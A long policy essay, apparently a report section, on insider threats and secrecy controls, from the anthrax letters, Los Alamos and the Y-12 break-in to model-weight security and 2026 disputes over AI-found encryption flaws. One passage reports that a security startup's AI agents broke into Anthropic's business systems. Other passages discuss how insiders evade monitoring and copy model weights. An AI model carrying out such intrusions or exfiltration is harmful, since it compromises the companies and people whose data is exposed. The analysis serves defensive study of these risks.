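In September and October 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins had acted alone. He was an anthrax specialist at the Army's institute at Fort Detrick, the laboratory that the CDC suspended in 2019. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

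The scientific evidence was weaker than the Justice Department had suggested. The National Research Council found in 2011 that the spores' genetics were consistent with their having come from a flask in Ivins's care but did not prove it. The council did not review the other evidence, such as Ivins's late nights in the laboratory before each mailing, and offered no view on his guilt.

A panel of mostly psychiatrists examined Ivins' medical records after his death. CBS News' *Panel* reports that he had left his psychiatric history off medical forms. He gave the Army the name of a psychiatrist he had seen about a year before it hired him in 1980, but background investigators never interviewed her or read her records. The panel concluded that his history would have disqualified him from a clearance, and so from working with anthrax. It also recommended changes to the screening of such staff,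 according to Lawfare.

The panel already knew whom the FBI blamed when it read the files, which makes warning signs look clearer than they did at the time. Investigators still should have called the psychiatrist. But a rule excluding everyone with a psychiatric history would bar many harmless people and lead others to avoid treatment or lie about it.

Congress tightened access to dangerous germs years before investigators settled on Ivins. Since 2003 everyone who handles select agents has needed an FBI check. The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) explains that analysts compare an applicant's fingerprints and personal details with criminal, immigration and terrorism records. The grounds for refusal include a conviction for a serious crime, a dishonourable discharge, commitment to a mental institution and use of illegal drugs.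 Using marijuana in the past year is enough for refusal, even in a state that allows it. The FBI also receives an automatic notice if someone it has approved is later arrested.

By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 checks and barred 500 people, or about 0.6 per cent. The Federal Select Agent Program refused access to 18 people in 2024, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully. These numbers do not show how many dangerous people the checks stopped, or how many they discouraged from applying.

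Ivins would probably have passed the check in 2001, because it relies mainly on official records and the evidence against him was in a psychiatrist's notes. A later rule is better suited to cases like his. Since 2013, laboratories that hold the most dangerous select agents, including anthrax, have had to assess each person's suitability before granting access, monitor them afterwards and give colleagues a way to report concerns. However, each laboratory designs its own assessment, so the rule's effectiveness depends heavily on how thorough that assessment is.

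The search for an insider also harmed Steven Hatfill, an innocent man who had worked at the same institute. The FBI's interest in him became widely known in 2002. The genetic work later led investigators to the flask, and they ruled him out because he had never had access to the rooms that held it. In 2008 the government paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million.

### The spy scare at Los Alamos

In the late 1990s American intelligence officials believed China had obtained secret information about the W88, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. Investigators focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American who worked on weapons software at Los Alamos. The laboratory dismissed him in March 1999. The FBI then found that he had copied large amounts of classified weapons data to an unclassified network and to portable tapes.

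Prosecutors brought 59 charges, none for espionage. Lee spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secrets and the government dropped the rest. The judge apologised to him. Nobody has shown that Lee gave anything to China, and information about the W88 had also gone to many offices and contractors outside Los Alamos. The laboratory did have a security problem, since a man with a clearance could carry off weapons codes on tape without anyone noticing for years. But the investigators were looking for a spy and settled on a suspect too early.

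In June 1999 a presidential advisory board led by the former senator Warren Rudman published *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*. The report called the Energy Department a "dysfunctional bureaucracy" that could not reform itself, and recommended putting the weapons programme under a more independent agency. Congress created NNSA that October as a semi-autonomous agency within the department. The missing hard drives, the purchasing scandal and the 2004 shutdown at Los Alamos all came after NNSA opened in March 2000. Giving the laboratories a new supervisor did little by itself to change how their staff handled disks.

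Congress also ordered lie-detector tests for many of the laboratories' staff. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) used a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people, ten of them spies, to show the difficulty of screening this way. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten, they would also fail about 1,600 innocent people, so only one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. Spies can also pass, as the CIA officer Aldrich Ames did while working for Moscow. The Energy Department has since narrowed the requirement, and members of the Human Reliability Program now need a counterintelligence evaluation only if they hold certain posts.

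The same arithmetic applies to any search for something rare, so a warning sign can justify looking more closely at someone without being enough to dismiss them.

### Fences, alarms and mock attackers

A nuclear site plans its defences against a "design basis threat", an official description of the attackers it must be able to defeat, including their number and weapons. Bunn describes setting it as a political decision, because preparing for a stronger attacker costs the operator more, while preparing for a weaker one leaves the public with more risk. Weapons sites must prepare for a larger attack than power stations do. The United States raised the design basis threat for power stations in 2003, reportedly to a force far smaller than the 19 hijackers of September 2001.

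The defences have to work in sequence. Sensors detect an intruder, and walls and locks must then delay him for longer than the guards take to arrive. Designers test the plan with computer simulations, some built on data from real small-unit battles. Guards also fight mock attackers with equipment similar to laser tag.

The exercises have exposed many weaknesses, but the guards know when one is taking place. In 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general reported that guards at the Y-12 uranium plant had even seen simulations of the planned attacks before a 2003 test.

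Eight years later, before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun named Megan Rice, broke into Y-12. They got through four layers of fences to the building that stores enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons, then hammered on its wall and poured blood on it. They had set off several alarms, but a new detection system was producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had grown tired of checking them. The cameras meant to show what had set off an alarm had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was construction work.

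The layers at Y-12 failed together because managers had tolerated faults in all of them. Suppose a site has three barriers and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, an intruder has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting past all three. If neglect also disables all three at once 2 per cent of the time, that chance rises to about 2.1 per cent, which is 21 times as high. Adding a fourth barrier would hardly help if the same managers neglected it too.

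Responsibility at Y-12 was split, much as it was for the drains at Pirbright. One contractor ran the plant and maintained its cameras, while another supplied the guards under a separate contract. NNSA later put the guards' contract under the plant's operator, which dismissed the guard company.

### When more guards mean less security

After a break-in, the obvious response is to hire more guards. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this can make a site less safe. His first reason is that a guard may be an insider. If each guard has an independent probability *q* of being hostile, the chance that a force of *n* guards includes at least one hostile member is

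*P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

With *q* at one in a thousand, *P* is about 0.5 per cent for five guards and 4.9 per cent for 50. The increase matters most where a single traitor could defeat the whole system, for example by switching off the alarms. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) illustrates this in *How a System Backfires* with aircraft engines. A second engine helps if the first one stops, but each extra engine could also catch fire and bring down the plane.

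The formula assumes that guards turn hostile independently of each other, but real guards share employers, grievances and politics, so traitors come in clusters. For the same *q*, this makes a force somewhat less likely to contain any traitor but much more likely to contain several, which is worse for the two-person rule. In 1984 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, received extra guards after she sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple. Two of her Sikh bodyguards then killed her together. Officials had suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter, but she refused because it would have damaged her claim to be secular.

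Sagan's second reason is shirking, where people do less because they expect a colleague to act. His third is that managers who feel well protected may take more risks. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of all three effects, the insider problem could make extra guards counterproductive. Shirking wasted effort and made the insider problem worse. Overconfidence did no harm on its own but left the site more exposed to an insider.

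Bunn accepted the warning but showed that the result depends heavily on the numbers assumed. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard has a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack, and each new guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought it more realistic to assume that each new guard reduces the others' chances by a fixed proportion. The table gives the probability that at least one guard stops the attack if the guards act independently.

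| Guards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each new guard subtracts 15 points | 75% | 84% | 83% | 76% | 56% | 0% |
| Each new guard cuts the chance by 15% | 75% | 87% | 90% | 92% | 92% | 91% |
| Each new guard cuts the chance by 5% | 75% | 92% | 97% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

The collapse to zero comes entirely from the choice of subtraction. Bunn took the large guard forces at many sites as a sign that people with security experience do not see such a collapse. He also pointed out that some guards at American power stations expected to run away from a serious attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. Having more colleagues might persuade them to stay and fight. One traitor among five guards could also decide a battle, but one among 20 probably could not.

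Nobody has published the data needed to settle the dispute, although mock attacks could provide some of it. For now, the argument is strongest against hiring guards in a hurry. Bunn found evidence that after the September 2001 attacks some power stations had overworked their guards, shortened training or weakened background checks. In one database of crimes at guarded non-nuclear sites, guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts.

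### Counting plutonium, germs and files

A nuclear site also checks for theft by accounting for its material, much as a shop takes stock. Accountants measure what the site held at the start of a period (*B*), what it received (*R*), what it sent out (*S*) and what it holds at the end (*E*). The material unaccounted for is

*M = B + R − S − E*

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50, ships 48 and ends with 101.6. Then *M* is 0.4 kilograms. This gap may be due to theft, measurement error or metal stuck in a pipe. If the combined measurement error is typically half a kilogram, and the accountants accept one false alarm in 20 checks, they will investigate a gap of more than about 0.8 kilograms. They can expect to catch 19 thefts out of 20 only if the thief takes about 1.6 kilograms or more at once.

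An insider can hide a theft by taking small amounts over time. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a trusted longtime employee of a Russian plant, stole 1.5 kilograms of its highly enriched uranium. He removed a little at a time, so the losses stayed within what the plant considered normal.

The errors add up over decades. The Energy Department's *Plutonium: The First 50 Years* (1996) put the country's unexplained difference at 2.8 tonnes, enough for several hundred bombs. The department blamed measurement errors and material left in equipment. This explanation has some support, since workers at Rocky Flats found about 28 kilograms of plutonium in the ventilation ducts. The accounts still had some value because a large, sudden loss would have stood out.

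Stocktaking is a much weaker safeguard for germs because they grow. Counting sealed vials can reveal a missing vial, but not a drop taken from one. The National Research Council concluded that if the spores in the anthrax letters came from Ivins's flask, somebody must have used a little of its contents to grow a new batch. It also concluded that preparing the powder could have taken anything from two or three days to several months. Even a perfect measurement of the flask before and after might have shown almost nothing missing. Ivins also looked after the flask himself, so he would have been the person reporting any loss.

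Stealing a copy of model weights leaves *M* at zero, so a company has to watch for the copy going out. The large size of the file helps. If a model has a trillion one-byte numbers and the machines holding it can send out only ten megabits a second, a thief would need more than nine days to copy it over the network. Text answers to customers are far smaller, so a company could set such a limit without interrupting its service. But the limit would not stop someone who walked out with a storage drive.

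Monitoring also fails if the insider knows how it works. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI, searched the bureau's own database for his name to see whether anyone suspected him. A Russian nuclear institute that Bunn visited switched off its more sensitive radiation detector every Thursday because work in the next building kept triggering it, and every employee knew the schedule. The equivalent insider at an AI company would be an engineer who maintains the access logs or knows which alerts everyone ignores. That engineer needs closer supervision than most of the people whose activity is logged.

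### Five levels of security for model weights

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND adapted the design basis threat to AI. Their *Securing AI Model Weights* identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the building, and defined five security levels, each of which should probably stop a particular class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough budget for one attack |
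|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or a hostile insider | $1 million |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state's cyber agency | $10 million |
| 5 | The same state's highest-priority operation | $1 billion |

Much of the advice for the middle levels resembles nuclear practice. A company should keep the weights in as few places as possible, give few people access to them and hire outsiders to attack its systems. Nevo and colleagues thought that level 5 was not yet achievable and that no company could reach it without help from national security agencies. The budgets assumed for attackers now look dated, because AI systems can do some of the work that attackers once had to pay skilled people to do.

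The leading developers' published plans from 2025 mostly fall in the middle of this scale. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described more than 100 security measures, including approval by a second person for access to weights and limits on outgoing data. The measures aimed to stop criminal gangs and most other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or state-backed operations. Google DeepMind's framework used RAND's scale directly, recommending level 2 for a model that could greatly help someone build a biological or chemical weapon and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. Both documents set out targets or controls, but only a determined attack would show whether the controls work.

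AI developers have also begun to share security risks with the nuclear laboratories. According to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer, and the government plans a shared cloud for scientific data. The classified weapons systems are on isolated networks, but much of the supporting work is not. A spy who could not get into the laboratory might try a partner with weaker security. An intruder seeking only commercial secrets might also appear to be probing nuclear systems, and the government might respond much more forcefully than to an ordinary theft. CSIS recommends strict approval and identity checks for anyone using the cloud, and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

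### Two breaches in October 2026

On 9 October 2026 authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (October 2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty, Ifeng reported in November.

If the accusation is true, the company's protections for its weights were irrelevant, because the target was conversation. People who build models know valuable methods, and a network limit cannot contain that knowledge. An employee can be loyal enough to pass a background check and still have a private reason to eavesdrop.

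Researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. The agents reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (October 2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or customer conversations. It said Cathedral had exaggerated the risk and broken the rules of its bug bounty program. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

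By Anthropic's account, the inner layer held when the outer one failed, as it should. But salary records and private messages would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service looking for recruits. In the study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, 92 per cent of attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a demotion or a dispute. A spy who can read a company's internal messages can find out which employees have recently been through such an event.

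The intrusion also resembled an unannounced mock attack, which makes it better evidence than a scheduled exercise. A company can't reasonably let every startup attack its systems at will, but it could permit a few vetted outsiders to do so at times they choose.

### Whom can an AI company vet?

An AI company cannot copy the Human Reliability Program on its own. American disability law generally lets employers require medical or psychological examinations of existing staff only if they are job-related and necessary for the business. A 1988 federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors. Companies may run background checks with an applicant's consent, but they cannot search classified FBI files. They also cannot give staff security clearances, because a government agency has to sponsor and grant those.

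Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers wider access to the government's vetting programmes and to its teams that test networks by attacking them. They present this as voluntary cooperation, which would burden companies little but improve security only at those that took part. Government vetting could reveal a link to a foreign intelligence service that no employer would find. It would also give officials influence over whom a private company may hire, so applicants would need a right of appeal like the one at the nuclear laboratories.

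Citizenship is the hardest issue because full clearances normally go only to American citizens, while AI companies recruit from all over the world. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* found that in 2022, 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. American employers generally may not prefer citizens to other people with a protected right to work, such as refugees and many permanent residents, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Rejecting people for their national origin is usually illegal too.

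Foreign governments do pressure their citizens abroad, sometimes through relatives at home, and a company would be foolish to ignore that. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing AI trade secrets. Prosecutors said he avoided immediate detection by pasting text from Google's files into a notes program, converting it to PDFs and uploading those to his own account. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office to hide his absence.

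But nationality is a poor guide to who will spy. Of the best-known Soviet spies at wartime Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs was born in Germany, and Theodore Hall and David Greenglass were born in New York. Ames and Hanssen were also born in the United States. A ban on everyone born abroad would have kept Fuchs out of Los Alamos, but also Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, without whom the bomb would probably have taken longer. After the Wen Ho Lee case, some Asian American academics called on scientists to boycott the weapons laboratories, so an institution can lose recruits because of suspicion even without a formal ban.

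A company can avoid much of this by limiting the number of people it has to vet so closely. Before adding a job to the Human Reliability Program, managers at nuclear sites must consider whether better locks or procedures would make that unnecessary. Most AI researchers need to run experiments on a model, but few need to copy its weights. If the company's machines allow experiments but prevent copying, it can limit the strictest checks to the small group who maintain those machines.

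## Controlling what may be published

A scientist can give away a dangerous result by publishing it, even if guards and network limits stop people from copying files. American officials have four main ways to prevent such publication, which differ in who decides, when they decide and what happens to people who disobey.

| Method | Who decides | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Congress, by defining the subject | As soon as the information exists | Prison, and a court can block publication |
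| Patent secrecy order | A defence agency, through the Patent Office | After an inventor applies for a patent | Up to two years in prison, and loss of the patent |
| Voluntary review | The author, after hearing officials' advice | Before publication | None |
| Funding condition | The agency that pays | Before and during the research | Loss of the money |

### Born secret, or secret by order

Government information normally becomes secret when an official classifies it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which is secret without any such decision. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on making plutonium and enriched uranium, and on using them to produce energy, unless officials have declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A physicist who worked out a bomb design without ever seeing a government document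 would hold Restricted Data. She could get up to ten years in prison for disclosing it with reason to believe this would harm the United States, and up to life if she intended the harm.

On its face, the definition of Restricted Data also covers a bomb design that a language model works out from public physics. Officials could not tell an engineer without a security clearance at the AI company whether the design was right, because the answer would be Restricted Data too.

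Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US Patent Office shows sensitive patent applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret for a year, and can renew the order indefinitely. The inventor can claim compensation. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years.

In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order after he applied to patent an encryption device. His chancellor protested publicly, and officials lifted the order within about two months. Such orders affect only people who apply for patents. AI companies can keep their training methods as trade secrets instead, and a purely mathematical way of breaking a code is generally not patentable.

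Funding conditions could reach much more research, but for decades the government chose not to use them to restrict publication. In 1985 President Reagan directed that the results of federally funded basic research remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that officials classify anything they needed to control. The newer funding conditions on dangerous biology mostly determine whether an experiment takes place, which avoids the need to censor its results.

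### The hydrogen bomb article

The government tested its strongest power in 1979, against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had deduced roughly how a hydrogen bomb works from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. The magazine sent his draft to the Energy Department to check. The department said the draft contained Restricted Data and offered to rewrite it, but the editors refused.

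Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in March. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would damage press freedom, but wrongly ruling against the government could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

The government's case soon weakened. A researcher for the magazine found detailed weapons reports, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons, then described the bomb's design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. One of them, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed it on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. No higher court ever ruled on whether the Constitution allows the government to treat a private citizen's own ideas as born secret.

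The court order delayed the article by about six months. Readers could also infer from it that Morland was close to the truth, since the government was unlikely to go to court over a bad guess. The disaster the judge feared has not happened, but this is weak evidence about the risks of publishing in other fields. Someone who knows how a hydrogen bomb works still needs rare materials, factories and an atomic bomb to set it off, while someone who reads about a flaw in an encryption method may need only a computer to exploit it.

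### A voluntary system for cryptographers

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own. It had few rivals in the subject until the 1970s, when academics began to publish important work on encryption. In July 1977 an NSA employee wrote to an engineering society, warning that speakers at a coming conference might break arms-trafficking law and that their ideas could have "more than academic effect". According to *Thomas Massie Fought the NSA* (Rachelandthecity, 2026), a newsletter hostile to the agency, the NSA said the employee had acted on his own, and a Senate committee agreed. The NSA then sought a law to limit what researchers could publish, but Congress did not pass one.

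The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. In February 1981 the group recommended that authors send their papers to NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes and would explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could go to a five-person advisory committee, and was free to publish regardless. Davida, a member of the study group, dissented. He thought restraints would hurt civilian research and that NSA had not shown a need for them.

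The system was voluntary, but the NSA had some ways to persuade scientists. According to Rachelandthecity, Bobby Inman, a former head of the agency, warned scientists in the early 1980s that the government might impose restraints if they did not restrain themselves.

Some researchers submitted papers in the 1980s, and the agency objected to only a few. In 1989 it asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new encryption methods by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But one of the paper's reviewers had passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it on the internet. The voluntary system faded, without being formally abolished, as the number of cryptographers grew. Many of them were outside the United States and had no reason to consult an American intelligence agency.

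### The bird flu papers

Neither H5N1 team had agreed in advance to let the US government edit its results, although NIH had funded both. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam had sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin had sent one to *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The government relayed the request, which was not binding.

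The journals' editors wanted to know how scientists who needed the missing details, such as those tracking bird flu in Asia, would get them. Officials could not set up a workable system for sharing them in time. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

The board reviewed revised versions of both papers in late March. It heard that Fouchier's altered virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, which made the virus seem less alarming than early reports had suggested. It then voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

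The only legally binding control came from the Dutch government, which required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper abroad. He applied under protest and received the licence.

Officials had asked for redaction only after the viruses existed, the papers were written and many scientists had heard the results. While the board was meeting, the US Government published its first policy on such research. If a project's risks could not be reduced in other ways, an agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or withdraw its funding. The policy at least moved the decision to an earlier stage, when the agency could still withhold funding.

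### December 2026

The dispute between NSA and the cryptographers has returned, this time involving AI companies. On 2 December 2026 NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the encryption in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In its own notice the same day, NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

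Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA did not specify which systems were affected. The agency urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agency also told these operators to remove several older methods, some widely used to secure websites.

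The next day The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Any further work would go to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some encryption while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the government, consulted it on "what to disclose and when", and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries, and they did not mention a pause. They said that the weaknesses did not affect the federal post-quantum standards, and that they would move their own systems to those standards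 in the first half of 2027.

Reports disagree about the pause. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked for a pause but that it was unclear whether every company had complied. It also reported that Google had told of progress too, and that private talks had been going on since the summer. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. A day later, *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Reuters report that all three companies had paused. The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

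The NSA is also considering broader rules, according to two unnamed people cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that these could include security clearances for sensitive work and limits on what commercial users can do with the models. The NSA might also see new findings first.

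Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) points out that it is unclear what legal authority NSA has for any of this. Restricted Data covers nuclear matters, and a secrecy order requires a patent application. The reported request most resembles the voluntary system of 1981, but that system covered only papers, and the request would stop the research itself.

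### When the tool refuses

A professor who ignored NSA in 1981 could continue her research, but a researcher who wants to use an AI model today depends on a company that can refuse to help. On 8 December Anthropic banned customers from using its Claude models to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, attacked the change the same day. He writes in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026) that the ban applies even to customers in the company's verification programme for cybersecurity work. Anthropic expected its new safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006 per cent of sessions on its Opus model, but acknowledged that they might block some permitted work, including the design of new cryptography and research in number theory.

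Six sessions in 100,000 could still be a large share of the sessions in which cryptographers do their research. This control also applies when someone asks the question, which is earlier than any of the older controls except funding conditions. A company decides without a hearing, and the penalty is losing the use of a tool that competitors abroad may still have.

Grubbs thinks big technology companies will negotiate exceptions that start-ups and academics won't get. He also expects the safeguards to hinder the engineers who must identify vulnerable systems and design replacements. His essay is a polemic, and he has a professional interest in access, but his second point is serious for a government that wants everyone to replace their encryption quickly.

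Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepts more coordination with the government than Grubbs does. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports delaying the disclosure of a dangerous finding while defenders assess it and fix their systems, but opposes slowing the research. She argues that people come to trust encryption because it survives attacks, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. The article discloses that she is a co-founder of a company that sells encryption products.

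In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) warned that limits on finding flaws could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, Geller (2026) reported that large technology companies and independent experts said controls would hurt national security.

Goldwasser's distinction is useful, but it does not fully address the fear of theft. A company that looks for more weaknesses will have more of them on its computers for a spy to steal. Stopping the search prevents that but leaves the weaknesses for someone else to find first. The choice therefore depends on how well the company can guard its findings and how soon a rival would find the same weaknesses.

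### What outsiders cannot check

Secrecy about encryption has a well-documented drawback. In 1974, while designing the cipher that became the US government's standard, IBM researchers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They built their cipher to resist the attack and, at the NSA's request, kept it secret. Two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, rediscovered the attack and published it in 1990.

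The secret lasted about 16 years and protected a cipher that banks relied on, which makes this one of the best cases for withholding. But some designers who did not know about the attack produced ciphers that it could break, such as Japan's FEAL in 1987. Outsiders also wrongly suspected that unexplained choices in the American design were an NSA back door, and they had no way to check.

The public is in a similar position now. Reviery's *What OpenAI and Anthropic’s cryptography statement says, and doesn’t* (2026) went through the joint statement line by line and concluded that it "answers who and says almost nothing about what". The statement's most important claim is that the post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses. This claim matters most because governments and companies are about to spend a great deal of money moving to those standards, but OpenAI and Anthropic named no outside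 cryptographer who had checked it.

Outsiders do not know whether companies are withholding findings. On 28 November, a week before the companies confirmed their findings, the mathematician John D. Cook saw a reason to doubt that AI companies were holding back encryption breakthroughs (Cook, 2026, in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*).

NSA is also a poor choice as the only judge of what to withhold. It has to protect American systems, but it also spies on foreign ones, and unrepaired weaknesses are useful for spying. If it saw every finding first, it would have some reason to let repairs wait.

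### How long would a secret last?

Withholding a result buys time only until someone else finds it. Suppose *k* rival developers each have a probability *p* of finding a weakness in any given month. If they work independently, the probability that none of them has found it after *t* months is

*P = (1 − p)ᵏᵗ*

If each rival has a 5 per cent chance of learning the secret in any month, then with one rival the secret has a 74 per cent chance of lasting six months and a 54 per cent chance of lasting a year. With three rivals, those chances fall to 40 and 16 per cent.

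The numbers are invented, but older cases give some idea of how much the number of rivals matters. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals agency GCHQ, devised essentially the encryption method now known as RSA. GCHQ kept it secret, and three researchers at MIT found it independently about four years later. Very few people worked on the subject then. In 2026 two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months of each other. The interval between their discoveries would be the best available evidence of how long such a secret can last, but the companies are withholding the dates.

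The formula is also too optimistic once officials issue a warning. Every rival now knows that the mathematics has weaknesses to find, so *p* has probably gone up. The lawsuit against *The Progressive* helped others in the same way. Secrecy also cannot protect messages that a spy has already recorded and is keeping until he can read them.

Even so, a few months may matter here. Replacement standards already exist, so the owner of a vulnerable system can start switching to them without knowing the old system's exact flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to need until the first half of 2027 to switch, and many hospitals and small businesses will take longer. The bird flu papers were different because nobody could replace the human immune system, and the people watching for dangerous strains needed the details.

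A delay would be easier to defend if it had an end date and if independent experts could see the findings in the meantime. The government failed to arrange such limited access in 2012. In their proposal on pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest tools for limiting access, including hidden marks that could trace a leak to its source and decoy records that raise an alarm when someone opens them. They acknowledge that the marks are hard to preserve when someone edits the data, and that a careless researcher might use a decoy by accident. A short proof is harder to protect than a large dataset because a reader can remember it. But a handful of vetted cryptographers, chosen by neither the NSA nor the companies, could at least test the claim that the new standards are safe.

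## Dissent and second opinions inside the laboratory

Outside scientists cannot correct a weapons laboratory's mistakes if they never see its results. The United States also stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, so designers now judge warheads from old test data, computer models and smaller experiments. An error could go unnoticed for decades. To reduce that risk, the government pays people with security clearances to look for errors in each other's work.

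### A second weapons laboratory

Until 1952 only Los Alamos designed American nuclear weapons. Edward Teller, a physicist who had left because he thought it was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly, campaigned for a rival laboratory. His main ally was Ernest Lawrence, head of the University of California's Radiation Laboratory. Oppenheimer's committee of scientific advisers opposed the idea, partly because good bomb designers were scarce, but the Radiation Laboratory opened a branch at Livermore in September 1952.

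Livermore's first two test devices failed in 1953, one so badly that it left part of its steel tower standing. In 1956 Teller promised the Navy a lightweight warhead for submarine missiles that was more powerful than Los Alamos thought realistic, and Livermore had it in service by 1960. Engineers later found a fault in its safety mechanism that could have made many of the warheads duds. Competition with Los Alamos had sped up the design, but it had also rewarded Livermore for making ambitious promises.

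Since testing ended, the two laboratories have mostly reviewed each other's warheads and competed less often to design new ones. The U.S. Code calls for ways to give each laboratory full access to all weapons data, so that these reviews can be rigorous. In 2015 a National Academies committee judged the reviews healthy but warned that designers had too few chances to compete. That could eventually weaken the reviews too, since people who have never designed a warhead are less likely to notice flaws in someone else's.

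The rival laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, are less independent of each other than they look. The University of California is a partner in the companies that run both, the National Nuclear Security Administration funds both, and both rely on data from the same past nuclear tests. If they share a misunderstanding, neither might catch it.

### A letter that nobody may edit

In 1995, President Clinton decided to seek a complete ban on nuclear tests and asked for a yearly report on the condition of U.S. nuclear weapons. Congress made the report a legal requirement in 2002. *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, a section of the U.S. Code, sets out the procedure. It was section 2525 of title 50 until Congress moved it to title 10 in 2025.

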